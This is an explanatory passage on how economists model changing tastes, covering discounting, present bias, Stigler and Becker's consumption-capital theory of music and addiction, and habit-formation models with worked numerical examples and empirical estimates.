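# How economists model changing tastes and agents that choose their own

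## What economists mean by a taste, and by a change of taste

In economics, a taste or preference is a person's ranking of the things that might happen to her, with ties allowed. Economists use such rankings to explain what people buy, how much they save and how they respond when prices change. Most of their models hold the rankings fixed while prices and incomes vary. But people do acquire tastes, for coffee, cigarettes or difficult music, sometimes deliberately. A smaller literature studies endogenous preferences, which depend on a person's own past choices, surroundings or deliberate effort. This raises the question of when a person who plans ahead would change her aims on purpose, since her present aims guide that choice.

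### Rankings, budgets and utility

Economists mainly require a ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The options must be fully described. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon the same day. Her tastes have not changed, because the time and circumstances are part of the options she ranks.

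A utility function is a rule that turns such a ranking into numbers, with a higher number for whatever ranks higher. In the same chapter's example, Jill lists foods on lined paper, with the best at the top and ties in the same row, then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function for Jill. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 7 and −4, because her choices determine only the order. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure it, so social scientists should rely only on the order of people's preferences.

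Suppose Ines has $200 a month for evenings out, and a restaurant dinner and an opera ticket each cost $50. The table gives her marginal utilities, which are the amounts each additional evening adds to her total utility. The entries shrink along each row because a fourth dinner in a month adds less than the first did, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

| Utility added by the | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
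|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Opera night | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

She can afford four evenings, so she takes the four largest entries, which are three dinners and one opera night, for a total of 26. Two of each would give her 25. Squaring both totals changes the marginal utilities, but 676 is still more than 625, so she buys the same things.

### Choices with dates on them

Most choices have consequences later on, and economists usually handle these with the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. A plan's value today is

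U = u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + …

where u₀ is the utility of the present period, u₁ that of the next, and β, the discount factor, is a number that is usually a little below one. An equivalent way to state β is through the rate of time preference σ, with β = 1/(1 + σ). Samuelson himself thought it arbitrary to assume that people maximise such a sum, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out, but the formula was too convenient for economists to resist.

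In choices over time, unlike in a one-off choice, the sizes of the differences between the numbers matter as well as their order. Without discounting, a plan worth 5 units in each of two months (10 in all) beats a plan worth 9 and then 0. Squaring the monthly figures keeps them in the same order but reverses the ranking of the plans, 50 against 81. Adding the same constant to every month doesn't change the ranking of plans of the same length, since they all gain equally.

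Under steady, or exponential, discounting, each further period of delay multiplies utility by the same factor, β. Present-biased discounting also multiplies all future utility by a weight φ, which is below one: U = u₀ + φ(βu₁ + β²u₂ + …). (Many economists write φ as β and β as δ.) For example, a person with φ = 0.8 and a daily β of 1 might choose between $100 on one day and $110 the day after, where each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Thirty days ahead, the options are worth 80 and 88, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the first day arrives, they are worth 100 and 88, so she takes the $100. Economists call this time inconsistency, because her ranking of the same options changes as they come closer and she abandons her earlier plan. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. On the day the $100 is available, the $110 is worth 104.5 to someone with a daily β of 0.95,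 who prefers to wait at any distance, and 99 to someone with a β of 0.9, who never does.

People do answer questions in this way, though Frederick and colleagues note that the experiments present both choices at one sitting, so readers must assume that the subjects would really switch a month later. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give the everyday example of a person who naps today and would gladly commit herself to exercise tomorrow. The size of the effect is less certain. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles and found present bias on average but large differences between studies. Some of what looks like impatience over money may also be difficulty with the calculations. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that the pattern was strongly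 associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own answers, and that it grew when they made the problems more complex.

Present bias is easy to mistake for a change of taste. The person who takes the $100 likes money just as much as she did a month earlier, and her choice differs only because the date has changed.

### Three things that people call a change of taste

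Suppose Ines comes to love opera and starts going twice a month instead of once. A friend who notices will say that her tastes have changed, which could be true in any of three senses.

Perhaps only her purchases have changed. If the opera house halves its price to $25, her $200 buys three dinners and two opera nights, worth 29 to her, and no other affordable combination does better. So she goes twice, though the numbers in her table haven't changed. A rise in income or a piece of news could have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop that preference once she stops believing it, even though she still wants healthy teeth.

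Alternatively, a variable inside her utility function may have changed. People who know opera enjoy it more, so let S stand for her musical training and let each opera night give her (1 + S) times the figure in the table. When S is 0, the row is 5, 3, 2, 1. When S rises to 1, it becomes 10, 6, 4, 2, and at the old price of $50 her best month is two dinners and two opera nights, with a total utility of 33. Her utility function is the same as before, but S has grown. Economists call S consumption capital, the accumulated effect of past consumption (skill, habit, tolerance) on the satisfaction a good gives now. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, noticed that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it, and he attributed this to a change in their character or tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that tastes neither change capriciously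 nor differ much between people, and they attribute the same pattern to a growing stock of musical skill within a fixed function.

Alternatively, the function itself has changed. In this version, it contained no S that lectures and practice could raise. Opera nights counted 5, 3, 2, 1 in Ines's old function and count 10, 6, 4, 2 in her new one. She buys two dinners and two opera nights, just as she would with better training.

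The discounted-utility model, as economists usually apply it, rules out both of these possibilities through separate assumptions. The first is that consumption at other dates has no effect on what a person gets from consumption today. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, this means that whether someone ate Italian food last night makes no difference to her choice between Italian and Thai tonight. Training violates this assumption, and so does habit, which they group with it. The second assumption is that u is the same function at every date, which a real change of function violates.

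Someone who saw only Ines's receipts could not tell whether her training grew or her utility function changed. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, goes further and treats the stability of preferences as strictly a matter of definition. Whenever behaviour shifts, an economist can either write down a new utility function or add to the old one a variable that changed at about the same time. If the economist finds no suitable variable, they can always assume that an unobservable one changed.

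### Why economists left tastes alone

This freedom of description is partly why economists stayed away from the subject. Robert Michael and Gary Becker argued in 1973 that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. Without one, "her tastes changed" could account for any behaviour and so would explain nothing. Jacobs also reports Milton Friedman's reason, which was that psychologists study where wants come from and economists work out what follows from them. Fixed tastes also make it easier to judge policies. Economists typically count a policy as good for someone if it moves her up her own ranking, and that test becomes unclear if the policy, or just time, changes the ranking.

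Some economists came to find these reasons less convincing. Jacobs observes that the charge of emptiness applies equally to fixed tastes, since a sufficiently complicated fixed function will also fit anything a person does. As evidence that tastes change, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites feeding behaviour that varies with blood sugar, sexual behaviour that varies with hormones, and the ordinary experience of no longer wanting what one wanted as a child. Frederick and colleagues consider the constant utility function convenient but unrealistic, and harder to defend as economists learn how tastes change. Some economists also had a policy motive. A VoxEU column on carbon emissions, *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, argues that governments can raise welfare by combining prices with measures that affect how preferences form.

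The encyclopedia also argues that self-restraint and the refinement of taste are hard to make sense of unless people can plan for their future wants. Of its arguments, this one matters most for an agent that looks ahead.

### Deciding today whether to acquire a taste

Suppose Ines does not yet love opera, but a course of lectures this month would make her love it by next month. The lectures are dull and lower her utility this month by 5 units. For simplicity, assume that only this month and next month count, and that β is 0.9.

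If her function is fixed and the lectures raise S, they are an ordinary investment. If she enrols, she gets 33 units next month instead of 26. The extra 7 are worth 6.3 today, more than the 5 she gives up, so she should enrol. Her tastes are the same throughout, so we don't have to choose which tastes to judge the decision by.

If the lectures would replace her utility function with another, whether she would accept them depends on which function she uses to judge next month. One possibility is the present standard, under which she judges future outcomes by the tastes she holds now. As an opera lover she would spend her $200 on two dinners and two opera nights, and by her present tastes that month is worth 25 units, one less than her usual 26. Sitting through the lectures would lower her utility by another 5 units, but she would turn them down even if they were painless.

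Ines could instead use the later standard, judging future outcomes by the tastes she will hold when they arrive. If she enrols, she will love opera and a month will be worth 33 to her. If she stays away, she will keep her old tastes and a month will be worth 26. The calculation is the same as in the investment case, so she enrols. It is less reliable here, though, because 33 and 26 come from different utility functions. Adding 10 to every total in the old function would change none of her old choices, but it would raise 26 to 36, above 33.

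Whether she accepts the lectures would be better evidence than her receipts. If she refuses a free and painless course, knowing what it would do to her, then a fixed utility function that includes training describes her poorly, because under that function she would be giving up 7 units for no gain. Enrolling would be weaker evidence. She might have a fixed function and be building up a skill, or she might expect her function to change and be content to let the new one determine what counts as a good month.

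## How fixed tastes can produce changing behaviour

If the opera lectures only add to Ines's training, they change how she spends her evenings but not her utility function. Stigler and Becker wanted economists to look for this kind of explanation whenever tastes seem to change. Their 1977 paper, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", is named after the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take the saying to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, give us nothing to argue about because they stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. An economist who agrees can't stop at "her tastes changed" and has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

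### The price of appreciating music

In ordinary consumer theory, households get utility from the things they buy. Stigler and Becker worked instead with the theory of household production, in which people combine purchased goods, time and skill to make what they actually want. Economists call these home-made products commodities. For a music lover the utility function is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she produces and Z stands for all her other commodities. Appreciation depends on her listening time t and her music capital S:

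M = M(t, S)

Listening time and music capital, S, both raise music appreciation, M, and an extra hour of listening raises M more for someone with more capital. Past appreciation and education both build S, while the utility function, U, never changes.

Nobody sells appreciation, but producing it has a cost. Let MP, the marginal product, be the extra appreciation that one more hour of listening yields. One more unit of appreciation then takes 1/MP hours, and if an hour is worth the wage w, the unit costs w/MP. The same unit also adds to the listener's capital, so that in later years she can reach any given level of appreciation in less time. If A is the value today of all that saved time, the full price of a unit of appreciation is

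w/MP − A

A is a sum over all later years. The term for each year is the capital that today's extra unit adds in that year, times the hours that a unit of capital then saves, times w, discounted at the interest rate.

Suppose an hour of Ines's time is worth $20, appreciation equals capital times hours, and her capital is 1 this year and will be 2 next year. Ignore interest, and assume nothing carries over beyond next year. A unit of appreciation this year takes her an hour, which costs $20, but it also adds 0.01 to next year's capital. She plans 100 units next year, which would take 50 hours with capital of 2 and about 49.75 hours with capital of 2.01. The quarter of an hour she saves is worth about $5, so the full price of a unit this year is about $15. Next year each hour yields two units and there is no later saving to subtract, so the price is $10.

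Someone who plans well keeps the ratio of the marginal utilities of M and Z equal to the ratio of their full prices. As the full price of appreciation falls relative to that of everything else, she consumes more of it. Marshall's listener, who wants more good music the more he hears, is responding to this fall in price.

The price of music appreciation may not keep falling as the listener ages. Her growing capital lowers w/MP, but A, the future benefit of listening now, shrinks because she has fewer years left to use what she learns, and a smaller A raises the price. When she is young, having one year less makes little difference to A, so the price falls. Late in life the price may rise again, and she may let her skill run down. Stigler and Becker therefore expected addiction to music to be stronger at younger ages.

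Beginners get the least enjoyment from the time they put in, so a short trial can understate demand. Samsun Knight imagines a recommendation algorithm choosing all the new music people hear in 1978. It plays early hip-hop to people used to disco and funk, detects little interest and stops recommending it, although they would have come to love the music after hearing it several more times.

For heroin, the sign of A is reversed. The user produces euphoria from the drug, and using it now lowers the body's later response. The full price of euphoria is w/MP + A, where w is now the cost of a dose and A is the value of the extra heroin that the same euphoria will require in future. As the response weakens, MP falls and euphoria becomes more expensive. "Harmful" refers only to this effect on later capital. The model implies that some people avoid heroin only because they foresee A. It also implies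 that people who foresee A and use the drug anyway are better off than if someone stopped them. Critics dispute this by pointing to addicts who check themselves into clinics.

### Why skill and tolerance can both raise use

Ines consumes more appreciation as its price falls, but she may not spend more hours on it, since skill makes each hour go further. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity falls when the price rises by one percent. Keep M = S × t, and set A aside. The price of appreciation is then w/S, the amount she wants is proportional to (w/S)⁻ᵉ, and dividing by S gives her hours:

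t is proportional to w⁻ᵉ × Sᵉ⁻¹

Skill raises her listening time if e is above one and reduces it if e is below one. For heroin, S stands for the body's response and t for the number of doses.

| | Music, e = 1.5 | Heroin, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | doubles | halves |
| Price of appreciation or euphoria | halves | doubles |
| Appreciation or euphoria | 2.8 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
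| Hours or doses | 1.4 times as many | 1.4 times as many |

A listener who used to spend 10 hours a month on music now spends 14, and a heroin user who took 10 doses now takes 14. Their use has risen by the same proportion, but the listener gets nearly three times as much out of music as before, while the user gets less out of heroin. If their elasticities were swapped, both would cut back. With e at 0.5, the listener would spend only 7 hours and still get 1.4 times as much out of music as before, and with e at 1.5, the heroin user would take 7 doses.

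McCain's *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* (1979) reaches the same condition in a different way, and adds that one set of tastes may then have several resting points. People with the same underlying demand could end up as fans or outsiders, and one country could settle on coffee and another on tea.

In Stigler and Becker's model, heroin use grows because demand is insensitive to price. They expected this to surprise readers, since economists commonly said that addiction causes the insensitivity. If the price of heroin rises by 10 percent and e is 0.5, users buy about 5 percent less and spend about 5 percent more, so a tax mostly takes money from addicts. The same price increase for music, with e at 1.5, cuts listening by about 13 percent.

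Gene Callahan, in a Mises Daily essay that borrows the paper's title, argues that this explanation is backwards. He asks where an addict's willingness to pay almost any price would come from, if not from a strong taste for euphoria. He also asks why heroin users don't switch to music, which gets better with practice, if everyone has the same tastes. Part of the answer is that people start with different capital and face different prices. The two economists more or less conceded that the rest is missing when they wrote that they would welcome explanations of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

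The elasticities are uncertain. *Demand*, a survey by Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette of research on the performing arts and cinema, reports mostly low price elasticities for live performance and higher ones for cinema. If so, the formula above implies that practised theatregoers go less often. The survey attributes the low figures to researchers usually calculating price by dividing revenue by the number of seats, which ignores that more expensive seats are better. The two economists' own estimate for theatre was close to one on average and 1.47 for the most experienced theatregoers, which would mean about 1.4 times as many visits when skill doubles. But they derived the 1.47 from how attendance varied with experience, using a model that assumes the formula, so it can't also be used to test the formula.

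Behaviour can also change because people are still learning what their fixed tastes are. In one model, people have a settled taste for theatre but don't know what it is, and each visit is a pleasant or unpleasant surprise. Experience then leads some people to go more often and others less often, whereas music capital grows in everyone who listens.

### Custom, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker extended the argument to three other kinds of behaviour that people often put down to taste. Habit, for them, saves effort. Suppose that finding the cheapest shop costs C in time and trouble, that the good costs p there, and that the shop's price then creeps up by a fraction k with each purchase. The cheapest policy is to search again after about

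n = √(2C / kp)

purchases. If a search costs $20, the good costs $10 and k is 1 percent, n is 20. The customer who goes back to the same shop twenty times pays about $12 per purchase, including her share of the search, while one who searched every time would pay $30. Old customs last for a related reason. When the world changes for good, older people have skills that suit the way things were and few years in which to profit from new ones, so they change less than the young, even if both want the same things.

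Stigler and Becker treated advertising as a source of knowledge, "real or fancied", whereas John Kenneth Galbraith held that it creates wants. Suppose a watch costs $300 and its buyer believes that it gives her one unit of prestige. If an advertisement persuades her that it gives 1.5 units, the price of prestige drops from $300 to $200 a unit, and she may well buy more of it. If plenty of other products offer prestige at $300 a unit, the firm can charge $450 for the watch. Firms in highly competitive markets may therefore have the most to gain from advertising, although the usual textbook account gives them no reason to advertise. This result assumes that even these firms can make their products stand out. Treating a false belief as an input to production also stretches the idea of a price, since the watch itself has not changed.

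With fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A person's distinction is the sum of what she gets from her surroundings and what she adds through her own clothes, reading or donations. When others take up a new style, she gets less from her surroundings. If she had 4 units from them and 6 from her own efforts, and the 4 drops to 1, she needs 9 from her own efforts to keep the same total. So she buys the new coat, though her desire for distinction has not changed. The theory also offers a reason why fashion affects cheap, visible, short-lived things such as clothes much more than car pistons. And it implies that a person's spending on fashion rises more when everyone's income rises than when only hers does, because her neighbours start to outdo her.

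### Whether the theory could be wrong

Stigler and Becker defended this approach mainly on grounds of method. Changes in taste, they wrote, come with "endless degrees of freedom", which was essentially Michael and Becker's complaint of 1973. Explanations based on prices and incomes have to follow demand theory, above all the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. Stigler and Becker asked economists to judge the assumption of stable tastes by its results, and did not claim to have proved it. They called it in one sense trivial, since it amounts to advice to apply standard economics as widely as possible. They still considered it demanding, because economists who adopted it could not hand the difficult cases to psychologists. They also noted that stable tastes, strictly applied, imply no time preference (β = 1), although they kept a discount rate in their own model for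 simplicity.

In *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?* (1989), Tyler Cowen doubted that they had escaped the arbitrariness. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he wrote that saying listening improves music's power to relax people is not radically different from saying it changes their taste for music. Joel Sobel objected in 2005 that the economist is free to choose the amount of capital, the production function and even the commodities. Jacobs, who has the same doubt about fixed tastes in general, calls the theory practically irrefutable.

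With e at 1.5, listening time is proportional to the square root of S, so some path of S can reproduce any listening hours we observe. If a person's hours rise to 1.4 times their earlier level, her capital in the model has about doubled. If they fall by half, it has dropped to a quarter. Listening hours therefore can't contradict the theory when an economist infers skill from them.

The theory is easier to test if the economist measures skill separately, for example by years of lessons, and estimates e from changes in price. The formula then fixes how much listening must respond to skill, whereas a free change of taste would allow any response. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette show that the restriction is looser when listeners also consider the future value of practice, because e − 1 is then only a lower limit on the response. If demand is elastic, listening must still rise with skill, and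 finding that it fell would be evidence against the theory. If demand is inelastic, listening may rise or fall.

The term A gives a further prediction. If Ines learns that next year she will move to a town with no music, practice loses its future value. The full price of appreciation rises from $15 to $20, so she should listen less now, although nothing about this year's music has changed. Someone whose taste for music simply drifted would have no reason to react to the news.

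Economists can measure something like a stock of past experience. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2010) compared the purchases of consumers who had moved between states with those of their new neighbours, who faced the same prices, shops and advertising. According to figures quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, about 60 percent of the gap in purchases closes as soon as people move, and the rest closes slowly. Experiences from fifty years earlier still affect what people buy. The immediate change fits a difference in what the shops sell and what it costs, and the slow remainder looks like the old stock of experience wearing away. But the paper describes the remainder as brand preferences, which fits the evidence just as well.

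Robert Pollak, a longtime critic of Becker's work, writes in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (2002) that, for explaining behaviour, it is "mere semantics" whether unobserved differences lie in people's tastes or in their household technology. In his view, the distinction can still change the answer to whether a policy makes people better off. He and Michael Wachter had also argued in 1975 that prices and tastes are hard to separate in this theory. When one activity yields two products at once, the price of each depends on the person's tastes, although the theory is supposed to use prices to explain behaviour without appealing to tastes. Listening to music, for instance, yields both enjoyment now and skill for later. In the example above, A was $5 because Ines planned 50 hours of music next year. If she cared more for music and planned 100 hours, A would be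 $10 and this year's full price would be $10 instead of $15.

These objections seem to defeat the broad claim that tastes never change, because no behaviour could show it to be false. They are much weaker against a specific model with a measured stock and a stated production function, which is more useful because evidence can show it to be wrong. Becker moved toward models of this kind in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), which uses two stocks, personal capital from past experience and social capital from the influence of other people. Pollak thinks Becker's later work gave up stable preferences altogether.

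### What such a person would change about herself

In the 1977 model, Ines can do a lot to change herself. She can take lessons, practise, or avoid things that would dull her responses. If someone offers her music capital for less than the value of the time it will save her, she buys it. If she used heroin, she would welcome a treatment that restored her body's response. Stigler and Becker suggest methadone as a possible example of a technology that makes an addiction less harmful.

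Each of these steps changes S, but she has no way to change U. According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice in general contain no genuine change of preference. Bradley's (2008) *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* shows how preferences can change while fundamental desires stay fixed. In one of its models, people revise their preferences only because they receive new information, and in another their prior beliefs may change as well. Only the most general model lets fundamental desires change too.

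Suppose someone offered Ines a free operation that would make her care more about music and less about everything else. She would judge the offer by her current utility function, U, and refuse it, just as she would refuse lectures that replaced U. At sixty she may regret never learning to play the piano, but she will still rank any two lives, each with its music and its skills, as she did at twenty.

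## Habits that raise the standard for later consumption

Practice makes music easier to appreciate, but past consumption of many ordinary comforts makes later consumption less enjoyable. Someone used to good restaurants enjoys a plain meal less than she once did. Economists call this habit formation, a milder relative of the tolerance that heroin users build up. Here, consumption capital is the standard against which a person measures what she consumes now.

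### The habit stock

In the basic model, a person's utility in period t is

u(c_t − γH_t)

where c is her consumption, H is her habit stock and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the habit. If γ is 0, this is ordinary discounted utility. If γ is 0.5 and she is used to spending $4,000 a month, then spending $4,000 gives her what $2,000 would give someone with no habit. The stock follows the rule

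H_{t+1} = (1 − d)H_t + d·c_t

where d is the depreciation rate. Each period a fraction d of the old stock fades and the latest consumption takes its place. Many economists set d to 1, so that the stock is simply last period's consumption.

Suppose γ = 0.5, d = 0.25, and a pay rise permanently raises a person's consumption from 100 to 200. Before the rise, she consumes 50 more than her standard, γH. In the first period after it, she consumes 150 more, then 137.5, then about 128, and the margin keeps shrinking towards 100. She remains better off than before the rise, but loses about half of the initial improvement.

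A larger habit stock lowers a consumer's utility, and it also makes an extra unit of consumption more valuable, because her consumption is closer to her standard. The second effect makes habits persist.

### Spending without looking ahead

The earliest models, including those in Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) and a 1971 article by Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, assumed that consumers are myopic. They choose well given their current habits, but ignore how today's choices will change those habits.

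Paul has $200 a month to divide between restaurants and everything else. His utility is ln(R − 0.5 × last month's R) + ln(200 − R), where R is what he spends in restaurants. He starts with no habit and spends $100 in the first month. He then spends $125, then $131, and eventually settles at $133, although his income and all prices stay the same. This is a steady state, meaning that consumption and consumption capital stay constant once they reach these levels. It is stable because any small departure shrinks to a quarter of its size each month. If his budget rises to $300, he spends $50 more in restaurants at once and $67 more eventually, so measuring only the first month would understate his response.

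Paul is worse off at $133 than he needs to be. A patient person with the same habits who looked ahead would settle at $100 a month, with a lower standard and more money for other things.

Someone who saw only the settled figures would think Paul had always wanted to spend two-thirds of his money in restaurants. Von Weizsäcker conjectured that a long-run utility function of this kind exists in general. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample and showed that, when habits depend linearly on past consumption and demand is linear in income, such a function exists only if the settled choices could come from a short-run utility function that adds up a separate term for each good, as Paul's does.

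### Holding back to keep the standard low

Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal in 1973 and Frans Spinnewyn in 1981 studied foresighted consumers, who take the effect on their later habits into account. The difference shows up even with two periods. Two people each have wealth of 100, earn no interest and do not discount the future. Their utility is

ln(c₁) + ln(c₂ − 0.5c₁)

The myopic person plans as if the second term were ln(c₂), so he splits his money equally. The foresighted person knows that spending an extra dollar early leaves her a dollar less to spend later and raises her later standard by 50 cents. She therefore chooses c₁ so that its marginal utility is 1.5 times that of c₂.

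| | Foresighted | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption in period 1 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Consumption in period 2 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Standard in period 2 | 16.7 | 25 |
| Period 2 consumption above the standard | 50 | 25 |
| Total utility | 7.42 | 7.13 |

Spending less early leaves her more money for later and lowers the standard by which she will judge what that money buys. With no interest and no habit, she would have split her wealth equally, so saving for its own sake does not explain the pattern. She is managing her later tastes, in the sense that what she does in period 1 affects what she will want in period 2.

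She does this with a fixed utility function over both periods, so she would gladly get rid of the habit stock. She would pay up to 18 of her 100 for a treatment that erased it between the periods. The myopic person would pay nothing in advance, but after spending 50 in the first period and discovering the habit's effect, he would pay up to 25 of his remaining 50.

Spinnewyn found a way to treat the foresighted person as an ordinary consumer. As Spinnewyn (1981) explains, the trick is to redefine the cost of consumption and the consumer's wealth. In the example, let z be the part of period 2 consumption above the standard, so that c₂ = z + 0.5c₁. The budget c₁ + c₂ = 100 then becomes

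1.5c₁ + z = 100

and her utility is ln(c₁) + ln(z), with no habit in it. She is now someone who faces a price of 1.5 for early consumption and 1 for later consumption. She spends 50 on each, which buys 33.3 units early and 50 units above the standard later. The 1.5 is a full price in the earlier sense, the market price of 1 plus the later consumption that the purchase makes necessary.

Her existing habits affect her plans like a loss of wealth. If she starts with a standard of 10, she needs 10 in the first period just to meet it, and that 10 raises the second period's standard by 5. She therefore plans as if she had 85 instead of 100. Financial economists later used the same idea. *An Isomorphism Between Asset Pricing Models With and Without Linear Habit Formation* (Schroder and Skiadas, 2002) shows how to turn known solutions for investors without habits mechanically into solutions for investors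 with them.

### When the surprise comes

With three periods, the myopic person also abandons his plans. His wealth is still 100 and γ is still 0.5. In each period he takes account of his current habit but assumes that it will not matter afterwards. He spends 33.3 in the first period and plans to spend the same in the other two. In the second period his standard is 16.7, so he spends 41.7 to get well above it. That leaves only 25 for the third period, when his standard is 20.8. This time inconsistency comes from his mistake about what he will want later, not from present bias, since he gives the future full weight.

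In *Habit formation and labor supply* (2010), Cremer, De Donder and colleagues let people respond to a higher standard of consumption by working longer. In their two-period model, myopic people save too little, regret it in the second period and retire later than they had planned, while foresighted people with the same wage save more and retire when they intended to. Cremer and colleagues cite Nicole Maestas's finding that one in five American retirees unexpectedly goes back to work. This fits the model, though people also return for other reasons.

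One proposal is to tax early consumption and give the money back. For the myopic person with 100, the formula implies a tax of 100 percent on period 1 consumption. If he gets back 33.3 as a lump sum, he consumes 33.3 in period 1 and 66.7 in period 2, as the foresighted person does without a tax. A tax of 50 percent would match the full price of 1.5, but it is not enough because he also underestimates how much he will want the money later. The same tax and refund would cut a foresighted person's period 1 consumption to 26.7. The proposal also assumes that the government knows γ.

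### What habits explain about economies and markets

Habits became popular in finance because of the equity premium puzzle. American shares have historically earned so much more than safe assets that investors with ordinary utility functions would have to be implausibly afraid of risk to explain the gap. Habits make small losses frightening because they take away a large share of consumption above the standard. If someone consumes 100 and her standard is 80, a 5 percent fall in consumption removes a quarter of that margin. Andrew Abel's *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses* (1990) derives a premium as large as the historical one for some parameter values.

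By the same arithmetic, people's fear of risk varies over the business cycle. If a recession cuts her consumption to 90 before her standard has adjusted, a further 5 percent fall removes 45 percent of her margin. John Cochrane's survey *The Habit Habit* outlines how such changes in people's willingness to bear risk, and the extra saving that accompanies them, could be central to recessions.

Macroeconomists include habits in their models because national consumption changes slowly. People who dislike falling below a standard, and know that spending more will raise it, adjust their spending gradually to news. This gradual adjustment helps explain why fast growth is followed by high saving, and it has made habits a regular part of the models that central banks use.

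Many of these models use external habits, in which the standard depends on what other people consumed. A foresighted person can see that her standard will rise but cannot prevent it by consuming less herself. If everyone in the two-period example is alike and each person's standard is half of what the others consumed, they all consume 40 and then 60. Their utility is 7.38, higher than the myopic person's but below the 7.42 they could each get by all consuming less in the first period.

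### How strong habits are

Economists usually estimate γ by checking whether consumption growth in one period predicts growth in the next, after allowing for interest rates and income. Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 such estimates from 81 studies. The estimates average 0.4 overall, 0.6 in studies of national totals and 0.1 in studies of households or individuals. The gap is still 0.5 after they control for 30 features of the studies.

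The difference matters a great deal for a foresighted person. The next table repeats the two-period example with different habit strengths. The last column gives the share of wealth a foresighted person could lose and still do as well as the myopic one.

| γ | Foresighted spending in period 1 | Cost of myopia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.5 | 0.5% of wealth |
| 0.4 | 35.7 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 31.3 | 20% |

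At the household figure, people lose almost nothing by ignoring their habits. At the national figure, they lose a fifth of their wealth.

The household figure seems the better guide to how much a person can gain by managing her own habits. *Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015), an earlier version with 567 estimates, separates internal habits, which come from a person's own past consumption, from external ones. The estimates average 0.66 for external habits and 0.27 for internal habits, but only 0.03 for internal habits in household data. National totals can also move slowly for reasons unrelated to taste, for example because households can't quickly change their rent or mortgage.

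But household data probably understate habits too, because surveys often cover only food, and over short periods. Shoes bought this month also reduce the need for shoes next month, so monthly figures can show the reverse of a habit. The 2015 version found little sign that journals' preference for striking results had distorted the average.

Muellbauer (1988), in *Habits, Rationality and Myopia in the Life Cycle Consumption Function*, concluded that the evidence favoured myopic habits. Studies of demand for particular goods had found important habits, but he found little persistence in American national consumption when he assumed that people looked ahead. The later national estimates are much higher, which weakens his argument.

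In *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, Zhou (2020) asked Americans on an online work platform to compare pairs of hypothetical spending histories and say which they would prefer. The first round had 359 usable respondents and the second had 139. Their answers imply that habits fade by about two-thirds a year and that other people's consumption accounts for about 18 percent of the habit. If so, most of a person's standard comes from her own past consumption, which she can control.

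Zhou also tested whether utility depends only on c − γH. If it does, offsetting a rise of 10 in the habit stock always takes the same amount of extra consumption, whether the person is rich or poor. The answers fit neither this formula nor the main alternative, in which utility depends on the ratio of consumption to habit. They were consistent with the basic idea that a larger stock lowers utility and makes extra consumption more valuable. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than real spending, but Zhou argues that no experimenter could afford to vary people's real consumption by thousands of dollars a month for years.

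Some behaviour that people call habit does not build up with repetition. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024), in *How Do Habits Form?*, ran an experiment with health screenings. Completing one screening raised later attendance by 32 to 36 percentage points, roughly doubling it, and completing a second had no detectable further effect. A model in which a habit stock grows with each repetition would predict a further rise. Attending a screening is quite different from getting used to a higher income, so the result bears less on the consumption models than on how people use the word "habit".

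### When a habit is worth forming

In the models so far, habits are a burden that a foresighted person puts up with. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, ask when it would be best to have a growing appetite. They model an animal that can fill its stomach with two foods. It dies unless it gets enough of a micronutrient, such as a vitamin, but it does not know how much either food contains. It therefore chooses the mix that gives it the best chance of survival.

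In the simplest case, the two foods are equally promising and the animal eats half of each. Then it tastes sugar in one of them. In nature, high concentrations of sugar occur only in ripe fruit and honey, which reliably contain many micronutrients, so sweetness is a good sign. With illustrative numbers, the animal should now make the sweet food two-thirds of its diet.

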